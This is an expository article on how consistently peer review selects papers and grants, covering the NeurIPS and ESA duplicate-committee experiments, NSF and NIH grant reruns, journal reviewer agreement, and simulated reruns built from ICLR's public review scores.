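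Bast's essay in Communications of the ACM, *PART 1*, gives different overlaps, 58% at ESA and 43% at NeurIPS 2014. The ESA figure is 7/12, the result if each committee had accepted its top 12 papers. The NeurIPS figure matches the early, mistaken estimates of the 2014 result. The actual decisions overlapped by 64% at ESA and 51% at NeurIPS. The gap between the two conferences could be chance, since one more or one fewer shared paper would have moved ESA's flip rate by nine points.

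The reviewers' scores at ESA are more informative than the overlap. They ran from −2 to +2, and Bast called a paper a clear accept if every reviewer gave it +2. Nine papers were clear accepts for at least one committee. Only two of them were clear accepts for both, and four were rejected by the other committee. A clear reject was a paper with at least one −2 and no positive score. One committee had 20 of these and the other had 17, and neither considered accepting any of the other's clear rejects.

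The NeurIPS 2014 counts were equally consistent with some papers being certain of acceptance and with none being certain. Bast's data better fit a process that reliably rejects about the weakest third of submissions and in which few papers, if any, are certain to be accepted. The choice among the remaining papers was still better than random. A lottery would have rejected about seven of the nine clear accepts instead of four.

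Bast considers the results an upper bound on consistency at computer science conferences. ESA has a close-knit community, the two committees followed identical written procedures, and Bast made an unusual effort to get members to reply in discussions. Larger conferences lack most of these advantages.

### Grant proposals with a second set of reviewers

The best-known rerun of grant decisions, by Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon, appeared in *Science* in 1981. They used 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), 50 each in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The NSF had funded half of the proposals in each field. New reviewers, recruited under the auspices of the National Academy of Sciences, rated all 150 again, with an average of nearly four reviewers per proposal.

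Cole, Cole and Simon ranked the proposals in each field by their old and new average ratings. They counted a decision as reversed if the proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. This happened to 25% of proposals, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on its own merits and those of the applicant, and about half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

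In *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (1985), the psychologist Stevan Harnad thought the researchers who had NSF proposals reviewed again had dramatized a modest finding, because nobody had made a second funding decision. In the original decisions, NSF staff also read the reviewers' comments and used their own judgment, and in economics they consulted a panel that the study did not replicate. The new reviewers knew that their ratings would not count. The even split between funded and unfunded proposals was also unrealistic for these programs, which had funded between 36% and 41% of new proposals in 1975, the year with the best figures.

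These criticisms do not apply to NeurIPS, where both committees made real decisions on a random sample of papers. But Harnad's objection to counting reversals does apply. He argued that the count adds nothing to the correlation between the two sets of ratings and only makes it sound more alarming. He considered the NSF study's correlations of 0.60, 0.66 and 0.62 respectable, and they are only slightly higher than the 0.575 at NeurIPS in 2021.

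The NSF study had a much lower flip rate than NeurIPS, 25% compared with about 50%, mainly because half of its proposals counted as successes. If average ratings follow a bell curve, two committees' ratings have a correlation of 0.6, and each committee accepts half of the proposals, each will reject about 30% of the other's choices. If each accepts only 23%, that figure rises to about 48%. A low acceptance rate can therefore produce a high flip rate even when the committees' level of agreement is ordinary. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) shows more generally that, in this kind of model, selection errors depend only on how reliable the ratings are and what share of candidates the procedure selects.

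Other reruns of grant decisions compared real panels. Hodgson's 1997 study used proposals that researchers had submitted to two similar Canadian funders in the same year. The funders agreed on 73% of the decisions, and their scores had a correlation of 0.59. In Australia, two panels of the National Health and Medical Research Council assessed the same 60 applications from early-career researchers without knowing which ones were duplicates. Both panels funded the same 23% of the applications, both rejected another 60%, and they disagreed on the remaining 17%.

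| Rerun | Papers or proposals | Average acceptance rate | Disagreement rate | Random baseline | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 166 | 26% | 26% | 39% | 49% |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 882 | 23% | 23% | 35% | 51% |
| ESA 2018 | 51 | 22% | 16% | 34% | 36% |
| NSF (Cole, Cole and Simon) | 150 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Australian early-career grants | 60 | 32% | 17% | 43% | 27% |

Disagreement was about a third below chance at NeurIPS and at least half below chance in the other three reruns. In the smaller samples, this difference could be luck. At ESA, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 26%, which includes a rate one-third below chance. The Australian result is harder to explain as luck, but early-career applications may differ more in quality, or be easier to compare, than conference papers.

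### What journals add

In the most famous attempt to repeat journals' decisions, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci (1982) secretly resubmitted 12 articles, each to the well-regarded psychology journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. The articles all came from prestigious departments, but Peters and Ceci gave the authors invented names and obscure affiliations, and made small changes to the text. Editors or reviewers recognised three of the articles. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in the methods.

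Critics noted that these journals rejected about 80% of submissions. At that rate, random selection would have rejected about seven of the nine articles, which is roughly what happened. Prejudice against unknown institutions could also explain the result, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations because Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under the original names. Reviewers might also have found the work less original two years after it had appeared. People still cite the study as evidence of how often a journal would reverse its decisions, but it is weak evidence because it used only nine articles and altered the authors' identities.

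Most research on journals instead compares the recommendations of two reviewers of the same manuscript. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, the proportion by which disagreement falls below the level expected by chance. It is 0 for random recommendations and 1 for perfect agreement. Rothwell and Martyn studied two neuroscience journals in *Is agreement between reviewers any greater than would be expected by chance*. Kappa was 0.08 for 179 papers at the first, statistically indistinguishable from chance, and 0.28 for 116 papers at the second.

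*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of agreement between reviewers, covering 19,443 manuscripts. Average agreement was 0.17 when measured by kappa and 0.34 when measured by a correlation or a similar statistic.

Kappa for the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 was 0.34, twice the average for journal reviewers. This does not mean that machine learning reviewers are better, because each NeurIPS decision drew on several reviews and an area chair's judgment. A fair comparison would use single reviews in both cases or whole committees in both.

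### When the papers are too similar to rank

Some of the bleakest results come from studies of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which distributes much of its money through a type of grant called the R01. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recruited 43 reviewers to assess 25 R01 proposals under conditions close to those of a real NIH review. Their main analysis, published in 2018, found no agreement between individual reviewers of the same proposal.

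Their mock panels also discussed the proposals, as NIH panels do. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 again means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.08 before discussion. Discussion raised it to 0.67 within panels, as members persuaded one another, but it was −0.05 between panels because each had settled on its own view.

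Discussion made little difference to consistency between committees at NeurIPS in 2021 either, but it helped at ESA. Bast compared how the two committees ranked the papers that at least one of them had seriously considered, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.63 when reviewers discussed individual papers, then fell to 0.58 after further debate and votes on the undecided cases. Discussion may have worked better at ESA because Bast had made sure that almost everyone replied.

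Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, studied the NIH process by having 412 scientists review 48 R01 proposals, with about 26 reviews per proposal. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' overall scores has a reliability of only 0.2, meaning that the averages from two independent groups of three would have a correlation of about 0.2. Reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, perhaps because past grants and publications are easy to count.

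Both studies used proposals that were better than average. The NIH had eventually funded all 48 proposals that Forscher and colleagues used, half of them only after revision. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) argues that selecting proposals this way can make competent reviewers look useless.

Their argument rests on how these statistics work. The correlation between two reviews of the same paper is

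variance between papers / (variance between papers + variance from reviewers).

If the papers' quality has a variance of 1 and each reviewer adds random error with a variance of 2, the correlation between two reviewers' scores is 1/3, or 0.33. If the same reviewers score only strong papers, whose quality has a variance of 0.2, the correlation drops to 0.2/2.2, or 0.09. The reviewers are as accurate as before, but the papers hardly differ in quality. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it also weakens the link between scores and citations among accepted papers.

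Erosheva and colleagues tested the argument on data from the NIH and the American Institute of Biological Sciences that covered all submissions. When they looked only at the best fifth or less, estimates of zero agreement became plausible, even though reviewers clearly agreed to some extent over the full range. This happened more often with the best proposals than with the worst. They advise against calculating agreement statistics for a narrow selection of proposals.

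The same reviews can show high or low agreement, depending on whether a study measures the distance between scores or how well the scores separate good applications from bad ones. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, found this in the records of four Norwegian funders. Reviewers for one of them, the Foundation Dam, gave closer scores to the same application than those for the other three, differing from the average by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. Yet the foundation also had the lowest correlation between reviews, 0.18, because its applications all received similar scores. The same effect may partly explain why *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of European Union research grants, reported very high agreement. It notes that the proposals were generally strong and had high scores.

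Agreement about funding also depends on where the funder sets the cutoff. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the best ones. Reviewers scored applications from 1 (best) to 5, and scores below 2 counted as fundable. Two reviewers who gave an excellent application 1.8 and 2.1 would therefore disagree about funding it, while two who gave a poor one 3 and 4 would agree, even though their scores were further apart. As a result, the percentages overstate how much better reviewers are at recognising weak work.

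Range restriction is a good reason not to conclude from the NIH studies that reviewers cannot tell good science from bad, but it is a much weaker defense of the funding decisions. A funder that has set aside its weakest proposals must still choose among similar ones, and the applicants it rejects go unfunded whether the reviewers were careless or the task was nearly impossible. Hesselberg and colleagues likewise argue that a process is unreliable if new reviewers would often reverse its decisions, whatever the cause.

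Range restriction also cannot explain the overall disagreement at NeurIPS, because the organisers duplicated a random sample of all submissions. It does help explain the results for talks and spotlights, which committees chose from papers that were already strong.

### Is machine learning unusual?

To compare NeurIPS with other fields, its committee scores first have to be converted into a single-review correlation. An average of several reviews is more stable than one review because some of the reviewers' quirks cancel out. If *r* is the single-review correlation and a committee averages *k* reviews, two committees' averages should have a correlation of

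*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The Spearman–Brown formula converts the correlation of 0.575 between NeurIPS committees in 2021, before discussion, into a correlation of between 0.25 and 0.31 for single reviews, given three or four reviews per paper. The figure for Forscher and colleagues' NIH proposals comes from the same formula.

| Reviews | Single-review correlation |
|---|---|
| Journals, average (Bornmann and colleagues) | 0.34 |
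| NeurIPS 2021 | 0.25–0.31 |
| Four Norwegian funders (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.18–0.29 |
| NIH, eventually funded proposals (Forscher and colleagues) | 0.08 |

Hesselberg and colleagues also cite earlier results of 0.17 to 0.37 for the NSF and 0.26 for the Austrian Science Fund. Machine learning is in the middle of the range if we exclude the NIH proposals, which varied little in quality. One machine learning review provides about as little information about a paper as one review does elsewhere in science.

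There is slightly more reason to think that machine learning is unusual at the level of whole committees, where disagreement was closer to chance at NeurIPS than in the NSF and Australian reruns. But the NSF comparison used rankings by average score instead of real decisions, and NeurIPS area chairs can depart from the scores, which could add inconsistency. Average ratings were only slightly less consistent at NeurIPS, with a correlation of 0.575, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 at the NSF and 0.59 for the two Canadian funders. Machine learning review may be a little less consistent than the best grant panels, but its flip rate is so high mostly because NeurIPS rejects three-quarters of submissions.

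## Why two committees disagree

Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to estimate that personal opinion makes up half of the variation in scores, but the rerun suggests a larger share.

### A model of a single score

The model treats every score as the sum of three parts:

score = the paper's shared quality + the reviewer's leniency + the reviewer's opinion of that paper.

A paper's shared quality is the same for everyone who reviews it. A reviewer's leniency is the same for every paper they score, and is positive if they are generous and negative if they are harsh. Opinion is the rest of the score. If a paper's shared quality is 6 and a reviewer usually scores half a point high, a score of 8 means this reviewer liked the paper 1.5 points more than its shared quality and their leniency predict.

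Most reviewers scored only about four papers, too few to estimate each person's habits reliably. Cortes and Lawrence therefore assumed that each part of a score (quality, leniency and opinion) follows a bell curve, and estimated how widely it varies. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2024) gives variances of 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for opinion. A calibrated score is the original score minus the reviewer's estimated leniency. Its variance is 1.28 + 1.27 = 2.55, and opinion accounts for about half of that.

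Reviewers' leniency accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the raw scores. When Cortes and Lawrence subtracted it, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.544 to 0.546. Harsh and generous reviewers are therefore not the main reason committees disagree. But their model corrects only for reviewers who mark every paper too high or too low by the same amount. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) considers reviewers whose scales differ in arbitrary ways. One might use scores from 1 to 10 while another stays between 5 and 7, and the model would treat much of that difference as a difference of opinion.

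### Why "half" is probably too low

Cortes and Lawrence simulated a conference to see what an even split between quality and opinion would mean for a rerun. They generated 100,000 imaginary papers, each with its own quality, and had two committees judge all of them. Each reviewer added an independent opinion, which varied as much as quality did. The committees averaged their reviewers' scores and accepted the papers with the highest averages. With three reviewers per committee and an acceptance rate of 23%, each committee accepted about 63% of the papers the other accepted, a flip rate of 37%.

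The actual flip rate was 49%. With only 166 papers, that gap could just barely be due to chance, but the committees' average scores provide a stronger test.

The Spearman–Brown formula, *R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), gives the correlation to expect between them. It holds because averaging *k* reviews divides the variance of independent opinions by *k* but leaves the variance of quality unchanged. If quality makes up half of the variance of one score, the single-review correlation *r* is 0.5, and with three reviews *R* should be 1.5/2 = 0.75. The observed correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of about 0.05, so chance cannot explain the difference. Solving the formula for *r* gives

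*r* = *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*) = 0.55/1.9 = 0.29.

The duplicated papers' scores had a correlation of roughly 50%, which Lawrence still took in 2024 as support for the even split. But each score was an average of several reviews, so single reviews must have agreed much less.

The 2021 experiment supports the same conclusion, with a single-review correlation between 0.25 and 0.31. Huang (2026, *The Review Lottery*) counted an average of 3.88 reviews per paper in the 2021 public records, which puts the correlation at about 0.26.

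The 2014 model probably overestimated agreement because of discussion among reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence fitted it to scores from early September, after reviewers had read one another's reviews and the authors' replies. As in the mock NIH panels, discussion can increase agreement within a committee without increasing its agreement with another committee. In the model, this agreement is attributed to the paper's quality. Huang identifies the same problem in models of ICLR's public scores.

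If discussion explains the whole gap, about 0.94 of the 1.28 was quality that both committees recognised, and the other 0.34 was agreement that arose within a single committee. Quality would then account for 37% of a calibrated score, compared with 29% under the averaging formula. On either figure, roughly two-thirds of one reviewer's score is particular to that reviewer or committee. The same kind of simulation, run with a single-review correlation of 0.3 and the duplicated papers' acceptance rate of 26%, would predict that about 52% of accepted papers would be accepted again on a rerun, close to the actual 51%.

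### How much more reviewers would help

The formula also shows what a conference would gain by collecting more reviews. The flip rates below assume bell curves, an acceptance rate of 23% and decisions based only on average scores.

| Reviews per committee | Correlation between committees if *r* = 0.5 | Correlation between committees if *r* = 0.3 | Flip rate if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 64% |
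| 2 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 46% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 30% |

Adding a second reviewer lowers the flip rate by eight percentage points, but adding a fourth lowers it by only four. Increasing reviews from three to six per paper at NeurIPS 2021 would have required about 27,000 extra reviews, and two committees would each still have rejected 40% of the papers the other accepted. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the additional reviewers would be as competent as the existing ones.

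### How a cutoff magnifies small differences

Committees can reach opposite decisions without disagreeing much. In 2014, a score of 7 out of 10 meant that the reviewer was voting to accept the paper but "would not be upset if it were rejected". A 5 meant a marginal rejection, and that "having it in the program would not be that bad". Suppose one committee gives a paper 7, 7 and 6, and another gives it 6, 6 and 5. None of the six reviewers feels strongly, but the averages are 6.7 and 5.7. Jacob Abernethy, who had served as an area chair, told Price that committees accepted almost everything above 6.5 and rejected almost everything below 6. The first committee would probably accept the paper and the second would probably reject it.

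With the variances from 2014, about a quarter of submissions would have a mean score within half a point of the cutoff for the top quarter. Two committees' mean scores for the same paper would differ by about 0.7 points on average, which is enough to move many of these papers across the cutoff.

NeurIPS 2021 let area chairs mark papers that the conference could bump up or down, which recorded how firmly they held their decisions. Beygelzimer and colleagues recounted the disagreements, no longer counting a poster acceptance and a rejection as a disagreement if the acceptance could be bumped down or the rejection could be bumped up. The disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%, so in about three in ten disagreements at least one area chair had been willing to go the other way. For 24 of the 203 disputed papers, however, each committee was unanimous, but they reached opposite decisions.

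### Equal noise or a random middle

Price proposed two models of how a committee might produce the 2014 result. In the "noisy scoring" model, which Abernethy suggested, each paper has a true score, and every review adds random error of the same typical size regardless of the paper's quality. The 2014 decisions fit this model if the error's standard deviation is between one and four times that of the true scores. A correlation of 0.29 between individual reviews of the same paper corresponds to a ratio of about 1.6, which is within this range.

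In the "messy middle" model, by contrast, only the papers between the clear acceptances and the clear rejections are decided at random. Both models can produce an acceptance rate of 25% and a flip rate of about half, but they give an individual author very different chances of acceptance. The table shows the chance that a committee accepts a paper of a given quality. Its last column assumes that 6% of submissions are clear acceptances and 38% are clear rejections.

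| Paper is better than | Equal noise (*r* = 0.3, three reviews) | Random middle, no clear acceptances | Random middle, some clear acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of submissions | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| 95% | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 67% | 50% | 34% |
| 75% | 40% | 50% | 34% |
| 60% | 23% | 50% | 34% |
| 20% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

If reviews are equally noisy for all papers, even a paper in the top tenth has a substantial risk of rejection, but a paper's chances rise steadily with its quality. If decisions are random only for a middle group of papers, improving a paper helps only if it moves the paper into that group or above it.

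Moving the cutoff helps to tell these explanations apart, because two committees that can reliably recognise the very best papers should agree fairly well on a short list. The next table compares the 2021 flip rates from Beygelzimer and colleagues with the rates expected from equal noise, given the correlation of 0.586 between the committees' final average scores.

| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Actual flip rate | Equal noise | Lottery |
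|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 89% | 74% | 97% |
| All except posters that could be bumped down | 16.0% | 63% | 55% | 84% |
| All acceptances | 22.7% | 51% | 49% | 77% |
| Acceptances plus rejections that could be bumped up | 34.4% | 43% | 40% | 66% |

Assuming equal noise gives a flip rate close to the real one at the actual cutoff and at the looser one. At stricter cutoffs, the committees agreed less than this assumption predicts, which suggests they found it harder to rank the good papers than to set aside the weak ones. The evidence is not strong, because the conference selected few talks and spotlights, chose them partly for broad appeal, and had some area chairs who forgot to update their markings when a decision changed.

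### What reviewers disagree about

The opinion term in the score model combines differences in taste, differences in how reviewers use the scale, and mistakes. Studies of the reviews themselves give some idea of how much each contributes.

Reviewers can agree about a paper's strengths and weaknesses but disagree about which matter most. Suppose two reviewers both give a paper 9 for novelty and 5 for rigour. If one gives novelty 70% of the weight and the other gives it 30%, their overall scores are 7.8 and 6.2. In *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) call such differences in weighting commensuration bias, a term from earlier work by Lee.

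The organisers of AAAI's 2013 conference tried to make reviewers weigh criteria the same way because they wanted exciting but imperfect papers to beat safe, solid ones. Reviewers scored eight criteria from 1 to 6, and were supposed to recommend a strong acceptance for any paper with at least one 5 or 6 and no 1s. A clearly written paper that was below average in every other way would have qualified, and many reviewers ignored the instructions.

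Noothigattu and colleagues instead used 9,197 reviews from the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence to infer a common rule for turning marks on each criterion into an overall score. They chose the rule with the smallest sum of absolute differences from the reviewers' own overall scores, requiring only that a paper with equal or better marks on every criterion not get a lower overall score. They then replaced the reviewers' overall scores with the rule's scores and selected papers by the new scores. Their selection overlapped with the real list of accepted papers by 79.2%.

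About a fifth of the program therefore changed even though the reviewers and their marks on each criterion stayed the same. Different weights probably caused only part of this change, because the real decisions also reflected discussion and the judgment of the people running the conference. Organisers can still use the method to find unusual reviews. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) measures the gap between each review's overall score and the one a common rule would give it, and reports that program chairs have asked area chairs to watch reviews with large gaps more closely.

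Scoring habits may also differ by research area. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 into 219 topics. Among papers with an average score of about 5, acceptance rates averaged 52.6% in the five topics with the highest rates and 6.6% in the five with the lowest.

That comparison uses the most extreme topics and combines six years. In 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics at the same score was 6.2 percentage points. Two topics with 50 papers each and the same underlying acceptance rate of 30% would typically differ by about that much by chance, so the typical difference between topics may be small. Still, a paper's topic helped to predict its decision after Xu and colleagues accounted for its score and year (*p* between 0.02 and 0.03), which is some evidence of a real effect.

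None of the simple explanations tested accounts for why some topics have a higher bar for acceptance. Reviewers in those topics were not more confident, and acceptance rates did not fall more steeply in areas that grew faster. Research communities may use the scoring scale differently, or area chairs may rely on information that the scores leave out. The data cannot show whether papers with equal scores in different areas are equally good.

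Differences between areas matter more for fairness than for the flip rate. A second committee for a paper on graph networks would usually come from the same community as the first, so it would be generous or harsh in the same way. In the score model, a generous community's higher marks would even count as shared quality. Area differences would mainly cause reversals for papers that straddle two fields, if each committee came mostly from a different one.

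Committees also miss errors. In the survey after the 2021 rerun, some area chairs and senior area chairs reported that one committee had found very similar earlier work, an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because each had a flaw it considered fatal. The committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal in two more papers, which the conference accepted on conditions that both committees set. Fatal flaws that only one committee noticed were therefore rare among the 203 disputed papers, but Beygelzimer and colleagues do not say how often lesser mistakes decided the outcome.

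### Whether papers have a true ranking

If papers had a single true order of merit, their authors should have a good idea of it. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked authors with several submissions to NeurIPS 2021 to rank them by scientific contribution before any reviews came in. When two co-authors had both ranked the same pair of joint papers without a tie, they disagreed about which was better 32% of the time. Random guessing would have led them to disagree 50% of the time.

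Authors disagreed with the conference about as often. When it accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher in 34% of cases. Authors were also far too optimistic. Their median estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance was 70%, even though the survey told them that NeurIPS had recently accepted about 21% of submissions. The conference accepted 25.8% that year. Predictions of up to about 35% were fairly accurate, but above that level, papers with higher predictions were no more likely to be accepted.

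Authors returned only about a third of the requested rankings, and those who replied may differ from those who did not. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that ranking papers objectively may be fundamentally hard or even impossible, since co-authors know their work as well as anyone.

A true ranking could exist even though co-authors disagree, because they may be imperfect judges of it. If their judgments follow bell curves with a correlation of *ρ*, they will disagree on a fraction arccos(*ρ*)/*π* of pairs, so a disagreement rate of 32% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54. By the same formula, two single reviewers with a correlation of 0.3 would disagree on 40% of pairs, and the averages of two NeurIPS committees on about 30%. One co-author is thus more consistent than one reviewer, and about as consistent as a whole committee.

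The comparison is rough. Papers by the same people may be unusually similar in quality, which would make them harder to rank, and a co-author may favour the paper they did most of the work on. Co-authors may also value different things, so each could have a clear ranking that differs from the other's.

The score model cannot settle the question either, because the shared quality in it is only the average opinion of the paper's potential reviewers. A larger committee would come closer to that average, but the average would be different if the conference recruited more theorists or more engineers.

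## What ICLR's public scores imply about a rerun

No machine learning conference appears to have published a full two-committee experiment since NeurIPS 2021. More recent figures are estimates, mostly from ICLR, which publishes the scores of both accepted and rejected papers. In autumn 2026, Huang used final ratings and found no robust sign that decisions had become less repeatable between 2017 and 2025. That same autumn, *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) used first-round ratings and found that they had become less informative every year since 2023. The two results are compatible because reviewers' scores move closer together between the first round and the final decision.

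### From public scores to a simulated rerun

The estimates depend on how much reviews of the same paper differ, compared with how much papers differ from one another. At ICLR 2025, first-round ratings of the same paper had a variance of 2.05, while the variance between papers was 0.49. The correlation between two ratings of the same paper was therefore 0.49 / (0.49 + 2.05), or 0.19.

Reviewers can choose only a few ratings, such as 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and ICLR has changed the scale several times. Both studies therefore assume that each reviewer has a more precise private score, equal to the paper's quality plus a random error, and reports the rating whose range contains it. They estimate the boundaries between ratings and the size of the error. Modelling the ratings this way raises the 2025 correlation from 0.19 to 0.22, because coarse ratings hide some of the agreement.

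The rest is simulation:

1. Draw a quality for each imaginary paper.
2. Give the paper two sets of reviews, each with new random errors.
3. Apply the same decision rule to both sets.
4. Count the papers that one set of reviews gets accepted and the other gets rejected.

Huang estimated the decision rule from ICLR's real decisions, using each paper's average score and the spread of its scores. Arbuzov and colleagues accepted the 32% of papers with the highest averages and broke ties at random. ICLR accepted about that share in 2024 and 2025.

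As in the 2014 model, "quality" here is only what reviewers have in common.

*An Open Review of OpenReview* applied an earlier version of the method to ICLR's scores from 2017 to 2020 and estimated that the flip rate rose from 25% to 34%. Both figures are probably too low, because the simulation treated a paper's average score as its true quality, and an average of a few scores is partly luck. ICLR switched to a four-point scale in 2020, which may explain part of the rise. The study adjusted for that year's lower acceptance rate, but this could not recover the detail lost to the coarser scale.

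The study reports standard deviations of 2.95 for paper quality and 1.72 for reviewers' scores, but these are probably variances with their labels swapped. As printed, they would mean that reviewers agreed closely, but scores from 1 to 8 can hardly vary that much in total. Reading them as swapped variances would give a single-review correlation of 0.37, close to the study's other measure of agreement for 2020, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39.

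### Final ratings from 2017 to 2025

Huang analysed 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers. The single-review correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.58 and was highest in 2017, when the data covered only 489 papers. With three reviews per paper up to 2020 and four from 2021, the simulated disagreement rate was between 20% and 25%.

That disagreement rate is similar to the one at NeurIPS, but the acceptance rates differ. In recent years ICLR has accepted about 40% of the papers that were not withdrawn before the decision, and two committees choosing at random at that rate would disagree on 48% of papers. Huang's simulated committees disagreed about half as often as chance would predict, whereas the real NeurIPS committees disagreed about two-thirds as often.

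Huang also tested the method directly by adjusting the ICLR 2021 simulation to match NeurIPS 2021's acceptance rate. The disagreement rates below exclude withdrawn papers.

| | Disagreement rate | Correlation between committees' average scores |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 experiment | 26.6% | 0.59 |
| Simulation with three reviews | 24.0% | 0.60 |
| Simulation with four reviews | 21.9% | 0.67 |

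The gap in disagreement could be chance with three reviews per paper (*p* = 0.15), but with four the simulated committees were too consistent (*p* = 0.008). The four-review comparison matters more because public records, which cover mainly accepted papers, suggest that most NeurIPS 2021 papers had four reviews.

One possible reason is that the simulation applies a fixed rule, while real area chairs use their judgment. When Huang made the decisions partly random, disagreement rose to 25.7% with four reviews per paper, which is compatible with the experiment. But random decisions cannot explain why the committees' scores were too similar, since the scores come before the decisions. Discussion is a more likely explanation, because this model, like the 2014 one, attributes agreement reached in discussion to the paper's quality. Differences between the two conferences may also contribute.

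The test is much better at detecting a model that is too consistent than one that is too noisy. Huang's simulation clearly failed the test with a single-review correlation of 0.7, but it still passed with 0.2, about half the fitted value for 2021.

The evidence that disagreement has risen is weak. With two reviews per paper in every year, the simulated disagreement rate rose by 0.62 percentage points a year. But the main simulation covers only papers that received a decision, and leaving out withdrawn papers makes committees look less consistent, as it did at NeurIPS 2021. Withdrawn papers grew from none of the 2017 records to 25% of the 2025 records. When Huang included them, the rise shrank to 0.21 points a year, which could be chance.

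With the actual number of reviews, there was no significant trend either, partly because ICLR had moved from three reviews to four in 2021. But Huang had only nine yearly figures, so the test could reliably detect only a rise of about 0.6 or 0.7 points a year or more. A slower rise, even one totaling four points over the whole period, could easily have gone undetected.

### First-round ratings from 2023 to 2027

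OpenReview overwrites a score when a reviewer changes it, so first-round ratings survive only if someone saves them before then. For 2023 to 2025, Arbuzov and colleagues used copies made when the reviews came out. For 2026, they used the pre-discussion scores that ICLR restored after a security incident. The 2027 data are a snapshot from November 6, 2026, early in the discussion.

The snapshot has 40,458 papers with ratings, well below the 56,000 or more submissions that unofficial posts implied. The posts may have counted submissions that authors never completed or that left the process before review.

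| ICLR | Papers with ratings | Reviews per paper | Single-review correlation | Flip rate | Top-tenth papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 3.75 | 0.27 | 44% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 3.86 | 0.23 | 46% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 4.05 | 0.22 | 46% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 3.90 | 0.20 | 48% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 3.09 | 0.19 | 53% | 25% |

The last two columns come from the simulation. A rerun would have accepted 56% of the accepted papers in 2023 and 47% in 2027, compared with 32% in a lottery. A paper in the top tenth by quality had a one-in-eight chance of rejection in 2023 and a one-in-four chance in 2027.

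Sampling error in the estimated correlations changes these results by only about one percentage point. The acceptance rate matters more. ICLR 2026 accepted 27% of submissions, and if the 2027 conference accepts 28%, the simulated flip rate is 57% and the risk for a top-tenth paper is 30%.

The simulation models a conference that decides on first-round scores alone. ICLR does not do this, but in 2025 it accepted 75% of the papers that would have got in on their first-round averages.

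### Why first-round scores became less informative

Between 2023 and 2025, when ICLR kept the same scale and review form, the variance between papers fell from 0.73 to 0.49. The variance among one paper's reviews fell only slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. Careless or overworked reviewers should have made that second variance rise, so they don't seem to explain why the correlation between reviews of the same paper fell. The correlation would have been even lower if one paper's reviews had varied as much in 2025 as in 2023.

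The papers became harder to separate mainly because a smaller share of them stood out. On this scale, an 8 is a clear acceptance, a 6 is just above the acceptance threshold, and a 5 is just below it. The share of 8s fell from 12.0% to 7.8% and the share of 5s rose from 32.3% to 35.6%, while the share of low ratings hardly changed. Papers averaging 6 or more fell from 21% of the total to 13%, even though their number grew by about half, because the total more than doubled.

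This is range restriction again, but across a whole conference instead of a preselected group of strong proposals. Agreement also fell among reviewers who said they were confident. Between 2023 and 2025, the correlation between two confident reviewers' ratings of the same paper fell from 0.27 to 0.20, while the correlation for two less confident reviewers fell from 0.20 to 0.16. An influx of unsure reviewers therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though confidence is self-reported.

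Arbuzov and colleagues cannot tell whether the new submissions were mostly middling or reviewers had become reluctant to give an 8. The share of low ratings held steady, which is some evidence that reviewers had not become harsher in general.

### The larger drop in 2027

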